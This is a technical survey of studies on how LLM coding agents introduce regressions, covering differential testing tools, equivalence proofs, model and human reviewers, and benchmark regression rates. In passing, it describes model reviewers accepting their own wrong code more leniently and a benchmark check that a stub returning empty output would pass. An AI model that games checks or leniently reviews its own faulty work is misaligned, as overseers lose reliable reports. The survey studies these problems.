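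| Method | Tests | Candidates | Changes with a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write any test that passes on the old code | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) | 3.6% |
| Write tests that detect general mutants of the old code | 754 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Treat the proposed change as a mutant | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 4.0% |
| Infer the change's purpose and risks | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 7.9% |

Across all the researchers' methods, including some not shown here, 22,126 tests produced 231 candidates. In a trial of about six weeks, the researchers selected promising candidates and asked 41 engineers whether the change in behaviour was intended. Eight cases were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures in production.

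About four in five messages therefore didn't lead to a confirmed bug, even though people had screened the candidates first. The yield would probably be lower on ordinary changes, because the system examined only changes flagged as high risk. The eight bugs also don't show how many others the tests missed.

Many false alarms came from the tests. Some used incorrect mocks, and others checked internal details such as the order of entries in a data structure. Failures in the test infrastructure caused other false alarms. An alarm seemed more likely to be real if behaviour had changed during a refactoring, or if a value had become null when nobody had edited the code that defined it.

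Automated judges, including several language models, helped discard poor candidates and cut human review by about 70%. When they called a candidate a false alarm, they were right more than 98% of the time, but Becker and colleagues point out that almost every candidate was a false alarm, so a judge that rejected everything would also have scored well.

### Reaching the changed code

*Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) presents Testora, a similar system for Python pull requests. Testora uses a model to generate up to 40 tests and runs them on the old and new versions in separate containers. If the results differ, it repeats the test to check for flakiness and removes unnecessary lines from the end of the test. It then uses a model to judge whether the pull request's description explains the difference.

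One pull request to the scientific library SciPy was supposed to let a function accept more types of array. Testora found that it also changed the function's answer for the same list of numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285, which the maintainers hadn't noticed when they merged it.

Hu and colleagues extended Testora with instructions for reaching the changed code and feedback on which changed lines the tests had missed. With the same model, GPT-5-mini, the new tool found differences in 350 of 439 pull requests, while Testora found them in 251. On one pull request, every Testora test failed because the model didn't know how to import the function.

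Generating more tests was less effective than giving the model this information. A version of Testora generated more than four times as many tests as the new tool but found differences in only 277 pull requests.

The new tool could still miss the billing fault. If a changed function is private, the tool looks for public functions that lead to it. But `find_user` is public, so the tool would give the model instructions for calling it directly. The resulting tests would probably find the new exception, which the issue requested, but might never run `send_invoices`. PatchDiff would be more likely to test the billing run because it starts from the functions that existing tests call.

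### Sorting intended changes from unintended ones

Most differences are intended, because most edits are supposed to change something. Pradel manually labelled 164 differences and found that 139 were intended and 25 were not. If dismissing each intended difference took three minutes, all 139 would take about seven hours.

A model can do some of the sorting. Pradel first asked GPT-4o-mini only whether a difference was intended. He then tried five questions, which also asked whether the change was important, whether randomness could explain it, and whether the test used public functions and valid inputs. The published accuracy figures imply roughly these results:

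| Method | Unintended changes found, out of 25 | Intended changes reported as problems |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every difference | 25 | 139 to dismiss |
| The model answers one question | 23 | 70 |
| The model answers five questions | 15 | 11 |

The five questions remove most of the false alarms, but the model then misses 10 of the 25 unintended changes. A team has to choose between spending more time on review and missing more problems.

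An unintended change can also be an improvement. When Pradel ran Testora on several batches of pull requests, it found 30 with unintended changes. Nineteen contained regressions, but the other 11 had accidentally fixed a bug. One change to the data library pandas was meant only to make grouping faster, but it also stopped a crash on missing values.

Sometimes the input is invalid, so neither version has a correct answer. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a study of Java repairs in which generated tests found differences in 16 of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. Ten of those 16 labels were wrong. The other six differences were false alarms, some of them caused by inputs that the program was never meant to accept.

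People don't always agree on what is correct either. In another study covered by the same audit, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. They weren't the projects' maintainers, who might have known more about the intended behaviour.

Computer time is a smaller burden than human review. Testora took an average of 12.3 minutes and $0.003 in model fees to check a pull request, and the tool by Hu and colleagues took about 16 minutes and $0.041. Becker and colleagues therefore focused on making the human decision easier. They describe the changed behaviour and ask whether the engineer expected it, without first showing the test. An engineer can quickly judge a value that changed from true to false, but needs much longer to judge a change in the order of a large data structure.

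Tools that rely on a change's description are also weaker when an agent writes both the code and the description. If the agent describes its edit as "skip customers without a user account", a model that reads that description may classify the missing invoice as intended. The original issue is a better guide because it records what the person asked for.

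## Judging a change without running it

A proof of equivalence covers every input, unlike a comparison on sample inputs. Review by a person or a model takes less work and can be done on any code, but it catches only the problems the reviewer notices.

### Why no tool can settle every case

No procedure can take any two programs and always decide correctly whether they are equivalent. These two functions show why:

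```python
def old():
    return 0

def new():
    run(program)     # any program, ignoring its output and errors
    return 0
```

They are equivalent exactly when `program` eventually stops. A procedure that decided equivalence for all programs would therefore also decide whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

A tool can still settle many cases if it is allowed to return "unknown" or run out of time. The two versions of an edited program are also usually almost the same, which makes them easier to compare.

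### A proof by hand

Suppose a shop sells every item in boxes of 20, and an agent changes how the program adds up an order:

```python
def cost_old(prices):
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        total = total + 20 * p
    return total

def cost_new(prices):
    subtotal = 0
    for p in prices:
        subtotal = subtotal + p
    return 20 * subtotal
```

The proof follows both loops together and shows that total = 20 × subtotal at every stage:

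1. Before the first item, both variables are 0, and 0 = 20 × 0.
2. Suppose the relation holds before an item with price *p*. The old loop then computes total + 20*p* = 20 × subtotal + 20*p* = 20 × (subtotal + *p*). That is 20 times the new loop's next subtotal, so the relation still holds.
3. After the last item, the old version returns total and the new one returns 20 × subtotal, which are equal.

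The proof covers lists of every length, but it assumes exact arithmetic. Python's whole numbers are exact, so the proof holds for prices in cents. But Python rounds decimal fractions, so for the prices 0.1 and 0.2 the old version returns 6.0 and the new one returns 6.000000000000001.

A proof can also be limited to certain inputs. The old and new `find_user` return the same result for users who exist, so a proof restricted to those users succeeds. An attempt to prove that `send_invoices` behaves as before for all customers fails at the customer without an account, which exposes the fault. But somebody has to ask for that proof, even though the edit was in a different file.

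### Checking with a solver

An SMT solver is a program that searches for values meeting a set of logical conditions, or shows that none exist. To compare two pieces of code, a tool translates both into such conditions and uses the solver to look for an input on which their results differ. Any input it finds is a counterexample that a programmer can run.

*sail-x86* (2026) applies this method to machine code. A language model proposes a shorter version of a block of instructions without running anything. The solver then looks for a starting state from which the two versions leave different values in the registers, flags or memory that matter. A check that takes more than 60 seconds counts as unresolved. The tool fixes some values in advance, such as those in the registers that index memory, so a successful check doesn't cover every starting state.

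Loops are harder to check because they can run any number of times. *Bounded checking* considers only up to a fixed number of passes through each loop. With a limit of five, a check of the two cost functions would cover every list of up to five prices, but it would miss an error that first appears with a sixth price.

*Regression verification* uses the similarity between versions of a program to prove that they are equivalent. Godlin and Strichman introduced the term, according to *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls* (2022). A tool can check the program one function at a time, starting with the functions that call no others. Once it has proved two versions of a function equivalent, it can treat calls to either one as the same unknown operation.

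In the invented project, the tool would start with `find_user`, then move up to `send_invoices` and `month_end`. If an edit left `find_user` equivalent, its unchanged callers would need no further work. But this edit changed its behavior, so the tool would have to examine each caller with the new version of `find_user`. Functions that call themselves need special rules, and the 2022 paper adds one for cases where the old and new versions call themselves in different patterns. The rule is incomplete, so some equivalent pairs remain unproved.

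### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant, such as Coq or Lean, checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) describes REM2.0, which moves part of a Rust function into a new function and then uses Coq to try to prove the old and new code equivalent, without asking the programmer for annotations. Such a proof is useful because refactored code can follow all of the Rust compiler's strict rules about memory and still behave differently.

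Proofs also need maintenance when code changes. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tests whether Lean proofs of correctness written by language models still work after the programs are refactored. Lean confirmed that each of the 458 refactored versions is equivalent to its original. A proof can fail even though the program's behaviour is the same. Such a failure creates repair work without revealing a regression, as a brittle test does.

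### Can models write equivalence proofs?

In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked five models to prove 200 pairs of programs equivalent. The two programs in each pair had between 25 and 86 statements in total, with a median of 42. They contained only whole-number arithmetic, conditions and loops, and were written in two small languages designed to be unfamiliar. In one language, a true condition selects the second branch instead of the first.

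Each step of a proof states how the variables in two pieces of code are related before and after the code runs, as with `total` and `subtotal` above. A checker tests each step and whether the steps fit together. A model may leave a step as an assumption for an SMT solver to check. In a second setup, the model could revise its proof after the checker reported errors.

| Model | Correct verdict, explained in prose | Proof accepted without feedback | Proof accepted with feedback |
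|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 94% | Over 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 79.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | About 50% |
| All five | 90.6% | 56.4% | 79.7% |

The verdicts alone are weak evidence of understanding, because every pair was equivalent. A model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%.

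A model can also reach a correct verdict through a false argument. Opus 5.5 did this when comparing two versions of a program that draws a fractal. One version resets two variables at the end of each pass through the outer loop, and the other resets them at the start of the next pass. Between those points, the same variable can be 0 in one version and 5 in the other, but Opus claimed that both variables match at the start of every pass. When it had to write a checkable proof, it replaced the claim with one that covered this case.

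An accepted proof may still leave much of the checking to the solver, which covers only a limited number of passes through each loop. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both ended with accepted proofs on the same 146 tasks, but Sol's remaining assumptions covered 6.6% of the program statements, while Luna's covered 76.6%.

The researchers kept only pairs the solver could verify by itself, so the experiment doesn't show that models can handle cases the solver can't. The programs also had no exceptions, files or calls between modules, the features that caused the missing invoices.

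Models were less reliable when they checked claims without the solver. Wang and colleagues asked each model to judge individual steps from its own proofs, and the models accepted 27 of the 411 false steps.

### Models as judges of refactorings

A model can also judge an edit without writing a proof. Gheyi and colleagues tested this on 226 faulty refactorings, defining behaviour as what a client can observe. The faults came from public bug reports about the refactoring tools in Eclipse, NetBeans and IntelliJ IDEA. The original programs were 3 to 28 lines long. In 185 cases the new version didn't compile, and in 41 it compiled but behaved differently.

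Each model received both versions of the whole program, before and after the edit, and had to identify the type of fault. If it reported a change in behaviour, it also had to write a test. The answer counted only if that test passed on one version and failed on the other.

| Model | Correct, out of all 226 | Correct, out of 41 behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.5% | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 38 |
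| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.7% | 38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 40 |

The 41 behaviour changes matter most, since a compiler would find the other 185 faults. The models did well on them, but the result depended on the settings. GPT-5.4 identified only 24 of the 41 with random variation in its output turned off. The models may also have seen some of the bug reports during training, because the oldest date from 2005.

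Every case in this test was faulty, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. In a separate check on 50 correct refactorings, GPT-5.4 rejected two and GPT-OSS-20B rejected seven. GPT-5.4 was allowed more reasoning in this check than in the main test.

Large projects often don't fit in a model's context, so the researchers also tried showing GPT-5.4 only a diff, which lists the changed lines and a little surrounding code. Of 44 refactorings of real Java projects, it approved 24, but the researchers had no independent way to confirm that those were safe. It answered "unknown" for 18, mostly because code outside the diff might depend on the change. The diff for the `find_user` edit would have the same problem, because it shows part of `users.py` and nothing from `billing.py`.

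### The BOBA-Bench review experiment

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) got much worse results from model reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, gives agents 20 requests in a row on the same project. For the review experiment, they collected 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. An implementation counted as wrong if it failed the request's hidden tests or broke an earlier test.

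Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told who wrote them. The reviewers had up to 60 model calls per review and could write and run their own tests.

On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Seven lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. Three strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. These are four of the ten:

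| Reviewer | Wrong implementations accepted | Correct implementations rejected | Pairs with both judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

GPT-6 Astra accepted about 40% of the wrong implementations and 42% of the correct ones, so its approval gave almost no information.

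The reviewers ran their own tests in 94% to 98% of reviews, but those tests failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of pairs. In a separate trial, four models wrote test suites from the request alone, and the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of them.

Some models also judged their own code more leniently, though they weren't told it was theirs. The three OpenAI models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of those by other models, so a second copy of the model that wrote the code is a particularly weak check on it.

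### Why the two studies differ

Weaker models are an unlikely explanation, because the BOBA-Bench reviewers include newer models than those in the refactoring study. The two studies set different tasks. A refactoring should leave behaviour unchanged, so the old program provides the expected result for every input, and the judge can show that a refactoring is wrong by finding one input on which the versions disagree. A BOBA-Bench reviewer has to work out from a written request what the new code should do, and if it misunderstands the request, its tests will be wrong.

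The BOBA-Bench mistakes were probably also harder to find. The refactoring faults appeared in programs that averaged 11 lines, and most of the faults prevented the code from compiling. In BOBA-Bench, the developers' own change for a typical request covers 73 lines, and the agent that wrote the code had already missed each mistake.

Scoring also accounts for some of the gap. A judge that flags every edit loses no points when all the edits are faulty, but it loses points for false alarms on matched pairs, which include correct edits. Scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since GPT-5.4 raised few false alarms on the 50 correct refactorings.

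Some BOBA-Bench implementations labelled wrong may be reasonable readings of an unclear request. Language models wrote the requests from the hidden tests, and three models had to rate each one as specific enough, but no person has reviewed the requests.

Neither study varied these factors separately. A small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) supports the idea that a missing standard of correctness matters. Claude found all five textbook errors in every run, including a search loop that stopped at the wrong point. Five other faults broke field-specific conventions, such as how an insurer calculates a premium for part of a year. Claude's detection rate for these ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much the code revealed about the convention.

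The earlier edit that replaced `None` with 0 for a customer's discount is a fault of this second kind.

### How carefully people review agents' changes

Human reviewers may know such conventions, but only if they look at the change. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub and found that 61% received no review. That figure alone doesn't show that people neglect agents' code, because many pull requests by people also go without review. A comparison within the same repositories is fairer:

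| Who reviewed the pull request | Written by an agent (9,616) | Written by a person (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI tools | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Only people | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 24.4% | 14.3% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of the pull requests written by agents and about 30% of those written by people. On agents' pull requests, 26% of human reviewers' comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. The other comments ranged from detailed criticism to just "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so the counts don't measure how closely anyone read the code.

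Reviewers also seem to become more accepting of agents' code with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The approval rate for people's pull requests in the same repositories fell over a similar period.

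Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, where reviewers look less closely after many uneventful reviews. But they didn't measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would also approve more of it and comment less.

Other evidence suggests that people do engage with AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, but they reported a largely similar range of checks for both. These answers are self-reported, and people may review differently under pressure.

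Reviewers' workload can grow quickly when developers use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. The number of pull requests roughly tripled from early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

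Reviewers don't appear to have given AI-written code less attention than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others. The decline affected the company's code as a whole. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, but developers can undo a faulty change only after someone notices the fault.

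## Regression rates for single repairs and refactorings

In a controlled trial, researchers give several agents the same change to make in code written by people, then run the same checks on every result. The checks can count a fault even if nobody has noticed it. But most of these trials report how many edits passed the checks, and an edit can fail them without breaking anything that used to work.

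### Bugs that need edits in several places

A *hunk* is one continuous block of changed lines. Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested four coding agents on 404 bugs that developers had fixed with at least two hunks. Of these bugs, 372 come from Java projects and 32 from SWE-bench Verified. The developers changed more than one file to fix 138 of the bugs and a single file to fix the other 266.

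The agents received the bug report and commands for running the project's tests. A bug counts as repaired only if every test passes afterwards.

| Agent and model | Bugs repaired | Edited every file the developers had edited |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.82% | 66.09% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 87.38% | 75.25% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.07% | 49.26% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 26.98% | 40.35% |

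Claude Code repaired at least 108 bugs without editing every file the developers had edited. Some of those repairs may be as good as the developers', and others may be incomplete in ways the tests don't detect.

The agents had an advantage because they could run the tests used to grade them. The bugs also come from public projects, so the models' training data may have included some of the fixes.

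### How scattered is a fix?

Nashid and colleagues measure scatter in two ways. *Hunk divergence* combines the number of hunks, *n*, with how much they differ from each other:

divergence = ln(*n*) × average dissimilarity between pairs of hunks

The dissimilarity of two hunks ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on their wording, their syntax trees and whether they are in different files. If the average dissimilarity is 0.5, a fix with two hunks scores 0.35 and a fix with seven scores 0.97. Twenty identical changes in one file would score about zero.

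The median divergence was between 0.31 and 0.40 for the bugs each agent repaired, and between 0.45 and 0.47 for those it didn't.

The other measure, *spatial proximity*, sorts fixes into five classes by location. The last two rows of this table combine the classes:

| Location of the developers' edits | Bugs | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 65 | 100% | 92.3% | 49.2% | 24.6% |
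| Several methods in one file | 201 | 93.0% | 84.6% | 49.8% | 32.3% |
| Neighbouring files | 72 | 87.5% | 90.3% | 26.4% | 19.4% |
| Distant files or packages | 51 | 92.2% | 92.2% | 35.3% | 23.5% |
| Scattered across the repository | 15 | 86.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% | 13.3% |
| *Any single file* | 266 | 94.7% | 86.5% | 49.6% | 30.5% |
| *Any several files* | 138 | 89.1% | 89.1% | 30.4% | 20.3% |

Nashid and colleagues conclude that accuracy consistently declines as fixes become more scattered. The table supports this for the two weaker agents, but Codex repaired slightly more of the bugs that span several files. The most scattered class has only 15 bugs, so one bug changes its rate by almost seven percentage points.

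All four agents failed to fix the same twelve bugs, and seven of those needed edits in only one file. Eight of the twelve come from JacksonDatabind, a Java data-conversion library with deep inheritance and many decisions made at run time. Hidden dependencies of that kind may contribute more to a bug's difficulty than the distance between the edits.

### Tests broken by the repairs

The study's regression measure is the net change in failing tests:

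regression reduction = failing tests before − failing tests after

A repair that fixes three tests and breaks two gets a score of +1, the same as a repair that fixes one and breaks none. A negative score means the repair broke more tests than it fixed. The measure leaves out patches that don't compile.

| Agent | Average score | Repairs with a negative score | Worst repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +2.17 | 1.7% | −80 |
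| Codex | +2.16 | 2.5% | −47 |
| Gemini CLI | −2.10 | 11.3% | −488 |
| Qwen Code | −1.50 | 10.4% | −543 |

The negative averages depend heavily on single disasters. Without its worst repair, Qwen Code's average would be about −0.1 and Gemini CLI's about −0.8.

These figures also set limits on the instance-level regression rate. It is at least the share of repairs with a negative score, because each of those broke something, and at most the share of bugs not repaired, because no successful repair left a failing test. The rate is therefore between 1.7% and 7.2% for Claude Code and between 2.5% and 12.6% for Codex.

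### What benchmark scores imply for current models

Leaderboards for SWE-bench and similar benchmarks usually publish only the share of tasks solved. That share still puts an upper limit on how often newer models break existing tests, because a solved task has no failing pass-to-pass tests. Among the 18 models that Goel and colleagues list, the best left 10.6% of its tasks unsolved and the weakest 36.0%, so at most those shares of their attempts broke a test that the benchmark runs.

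The actual rates are probably well below these limits, since many failed attempts don't produce the requested behaviour but break nothing else. But SWE-bench doesn't run the whole test suite, so it misses some regressions.

The direct measurements described earlier are a poor guide to ordinary repairs by the best models of late 2026, because *TensorBench* uses a single compiler-based framework and the TDAD trial's baseline test-level rate of 6.08% comes from a small model.

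### Checking that a refactoring happened

Running the old tests can show that a refactoring preserved the code's behaviour, but an agent that changes nothing passes them too, so the grader must also confirm that the agent restructured the code as requested.

*RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) checks only the structure of the edited code. Its 100 tasks come from nine Python repositories and require edits in 2 to 31 files, averaging 4.3. Small test programs read the syntax trees of the edited files and look for the expected classes, parameters and imports.

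One task concerns `gunzip`, a decompression function in the web-crawling library Scrapy. The agent must put the function's parameters into a new class, `GunzipParams`, and update every use. This version would pass the check on the function itself:

```python
def gunzip(params: GunzipParams) -> bytes:
    return b""
```

It returns an empty result for every file, but the check looks only at the parameter and return types. The checks can also reject working code, for example if an agent imports the whole module instead of the names the test expects. The agents were instructed not to run the repositories' own tests, so a RefactorBench score gives little information about regressions.

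The original results are now old. With the most detailed instructions, GPT-4 solved 27% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 35%. A human developer given shorter instructions and five minutes per task solved 87%. No model solved a task that required changes in more than six files.

Part of the difficulty came from the agent software, which rejected edits that introduced errors. A refactoring across files often has to break the code temporarily. If an agent renames a function, for instance, calls to the old name fail until the agent updates them. The safeguard helps with small bug fixes but can block a correct refactoring halfway through.

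*SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) checks both the structure and the behaviour of refactored code. It uses 1,099 refactorings made by the developers of 18 Java projects, excluding any mixed with other changes. A model's version must compile and pass the project's tests, and a tool called RefactoringMiner must detect the requested refactoring in it.

Of these tasks, 922 consist of one operation, such as extracting part of a method into a new method. The other 177 combine two operations, such as extracting a method and moving it to another class, which usually involves more than one file. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.1-Codex, succeeded on 39.4% of the two-operation tasks. Some of its failures may have preserved behaviour without making the requested change, so the regression rate may be lower than 60.6%. RefactoringMiner also misses about 6% of refactorings, so a few correct answers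 may count as failures.

### Where refactorings across files fail

*RefactorPlatform* (Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models on the RefactorBench tasks with the detailed instructions. It tested each model with ordinary text search, and then with an added search index that divides the code at boundaries such as the start of a function.

| Model | Text search | With the index |
|---|---|---|
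| Qwen3.6 Flash | 73% | 86% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 71% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77% | 89% |

Each figure comes from one run, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. An index that cut files into fixed-length pieces lowered Qwen's score to 57%. With the better index, Qwen passed 86% of tasks when the instructions described the change in detail, but only 56% when they were vague.

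Ben Amor and colleagues say their pass rates reflect behaviour-preserving changes, but for these Python tasks they use the same structural checks as RefactorBench, which can't establish that behaviour is preserved.

They also sorted 112 failures from 300 exploratory runs:

| Failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Passed some checks but missed one or two files | 27.7% |
| Wrong logic or a failed assertion | 26.8% |
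| Missing import or broken reference | 23.2% |
| Failed every check | 11.6% |
| Ran out of time | 8.9% |
| Made no structural edits | 1.8% |

About half the failures were missed files or broken references. In one Ansible task, the agent moved helper functions and updated nine imports in the main code, but overlooked the test files. In a Django task, it added an optional `log` setting to a function but didn't update two callers to pass it. Calls that leave out an optional setting still work, so the Django failure is an unfinished change but not necessarily a regression.

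In a smaller trial on SWE-Refactor's combined tasks, GPT-5 mini succeeded on 15 of 75 tasks (20%) at the first attempt. When it could see the compiler's errors and try again, it succeeded on 28 of 33 tasks (85%). The two sets of tasks differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The results cover compilation and RefactoringMiner but include no test runs, so the 85% doesn't show that the code still behaved as before.

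### Damage outside the refactored file

An October 2026 study, *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, examines whether refactoring affects files that the model did not edit. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, refactored 150 Java files under two set-ups, producing 1,455 complete results that each changed one file. The models had information about which other files used the code and were instructed to preserve its public interface.

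In 106 results (7.3%), the new file no longer contained something that a caller in another file used. Of these, 28 affected one caller and 17 affected more than 20. One refactoring of `IntMath.java`, from Google's Guava library, affected 42 callers. Files with more functions used elsewhere tended to have more of these results.

The researchers found these callers by matching patterns in the source text, without compiling the projects. This method can confuse functions that share a name and can miss calls determined only at run time. The 7.3% is therefore an estimate of broken links between files, not a count of observed failures.

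A wider check for changes in conditions, exception handling and important calls flagged 19.9% of the results. Some of those changes may be harmless, since restructuring a condition is a normal part of refactoring.

The study also labels 93.8% of the results "high risk", but this label comes from a screening rule and does not measure defects. Five changes to a file's imports and other dependencies are enough to trigger the rule. Tests gave a clear outcome for only 65 results, of which 60 passed and five (7.7%) had regressions. The rule had labelled 50 of the 60 passing results high risk.

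Splitting the work among several model calls, with separate planning and checking steps, made little difference. In 705 matched pairs, this setup broke a detected caller in 7.0% of cases, compared with 8.1% for a single prompt, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

### Refactoring one method or class

In *RefactorAssist*, Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026) asked older models to refactor single methods or classes from ten Java projects, then ran the tests linked to that code. The median share of refactorings that compiled and passed on the first attempt ranged from 66.1% for StarCoder2 to 80.8% for GPT-4o. Rates were about the same for whole classes as for single methods.

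Of 300 failures classified by cause, the largest group (24.3%) involved misunderstood context or invented code. Inconsistent renaming caused 15.3%, added functionality 13.7%, and unhandled edge cases 9%.

Their repair tool first fixes simple mistakes, such as deleted imports and missing brackets, without using a model. This raised one pass rate from 68.4% to 80.3%, so a compiler would catch many of the mistakes behind these failures. The tool then gives a model up to ten attempts to fix the remaining errors. The best set-up reached 94.2%, but the tool repairs the code until it passes the same tests that measure success. The final rate is therefore weaker evidence about behaviour that those tests don't cover.

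*Refactoring with LLMs* (Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues, 2025) counted new test failures separately for 11 types of refactoring. The 53 examples came from two Java projects, ANTLR4 and JUnit, and each model's answer replaced the original method or class.

Almost all the damage came from replacing nested conditions with early returns. For that type, GPT-4o-mini's answers caused an average of 3.4 new test failures, while DeepSeek-V3's caused 0.03. Every other type averaged less than 0.05 for both models. An early return can skip code that used to run:

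```python
# before
def close_order(order):
    if order.paid:
        ship(order)
    record(order)

# after
def close_order(order):
    if not order.paid:
        return
    ship(order)
    record(order)
```

The new version looks simpler, but it no longer records unpaid orders.

The low averages for other types are partly a result of the study's method, because code that doesn't compile can't fail a test. When the task was to change a function's name or parameters, only 35% of GPT-4o-mini's answers and 22% of DeepSeek-V3's compiled. Replacing one method leaves its callers in other files unchanged, so even a sensible new name could stop the project from compiling.

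### Comparing the results

| Study | Models | Date | Files changed | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nashid and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5; GPT-5 | 2025–26 | One or several | Repairs that left more tests failing | 1.7%; 2.5% |
| Nashid and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-Flash; Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025–26 | One or several | Repairs that left more tests failing | 10.4%; 11.3% |
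| Ben Amor and colleagues | Four models, with the better index | 2026 | 2 to 31 | Failed structural checks | 11% to 22% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5.1-Codex | 2026 | Usually several | Combined refactorings that failed any check | 60.6% |
| *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* | Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 2026 | One | Detected broken callers | 7.3% |
| *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* | Part of the same set | 2026 | One | Regressions among 65 clear test results | 7.7% |
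| Cordeiro and colleagues | StarCoder2 to GPT-4o | 2026 | One | Failed to compile or failed a test | 19.2% to 33.9% |
| Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3; GPT-4o-mini | 2025 | One | New test failures per answer, worst type only | 0.03; 3.4 |

An average of these figures would have no clear meaning, because the studies treat the same mistake differently. For example, if an agent renames a Java function without updating its callers, the project no longer compiles. Nashid and colleagues exclude such a patch from their regression measure, while SWE-Refactor and RefactorAssist count it as a failure. Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues record a compilation failure but no new test failures, and the October 2026 study records a broken caller.

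A Java version of the `find_user` edit could leave the interface unchanged, so the October study would detect no broken caller, though its wider check might flag the new exception. The studies that run tests would catch the missing invoices only if they had a test like `test_no_account`. Dristi and Dwyer's fuzzing rates count any difference in output, so they don't belong in the same average either.

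## Regressions over a sequence of edits

In the trials in the previous section, an agent makes a single change to code written by people. In a real project, each new edit builds on the code left by the last one, including any faults.

### How small risks add up

If each request fails independently with probability *h*, the chance that *n* requests all succeed is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, the same formula as for a flaky test that keeps passing. At a failure rate of 4.5% per request, the chance that 20 requests all succeed is 0.955²⁰, or about 40%. Halving the failure rate raises that chance to 63%.

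| Failure rate per request | 5 requests all succeed | 20 requests all succeed | 50 requests all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 4.5% | 79% | 40% | 10% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |

The formula assumes that every request carries the same risk, whatever happened before. Real projects differ in difficulty, which makes long runs without a failure more common than the formula predicts. Suppose half of all projects have a failure rate of 1% per request and the other half 8%. The average is still 4.5%, but 82% of the easy projects and 19% of the hard ones get through 20 requests without a failure. That is 50% of all projects, compared with the formula's prediction of 40%.

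A failure can also make the next one more likely, because a later request may rely on behaviour that is now broken or missing. This can increase how much is broken by the end, but it doesn't change the chance of a clean run, because a run stops being clean at the first failure. An agent may also repair an earlier mistake, so a project that broke along the way can still work at the end.

### Twenty rounds in SWE-CI

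*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python repositories. The versions in each pair are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. Agents start from the older version and have up to 20 rounds to make it pass the newer version's tests. In each round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent edits the code to meet them. A separate system then runs the tests.

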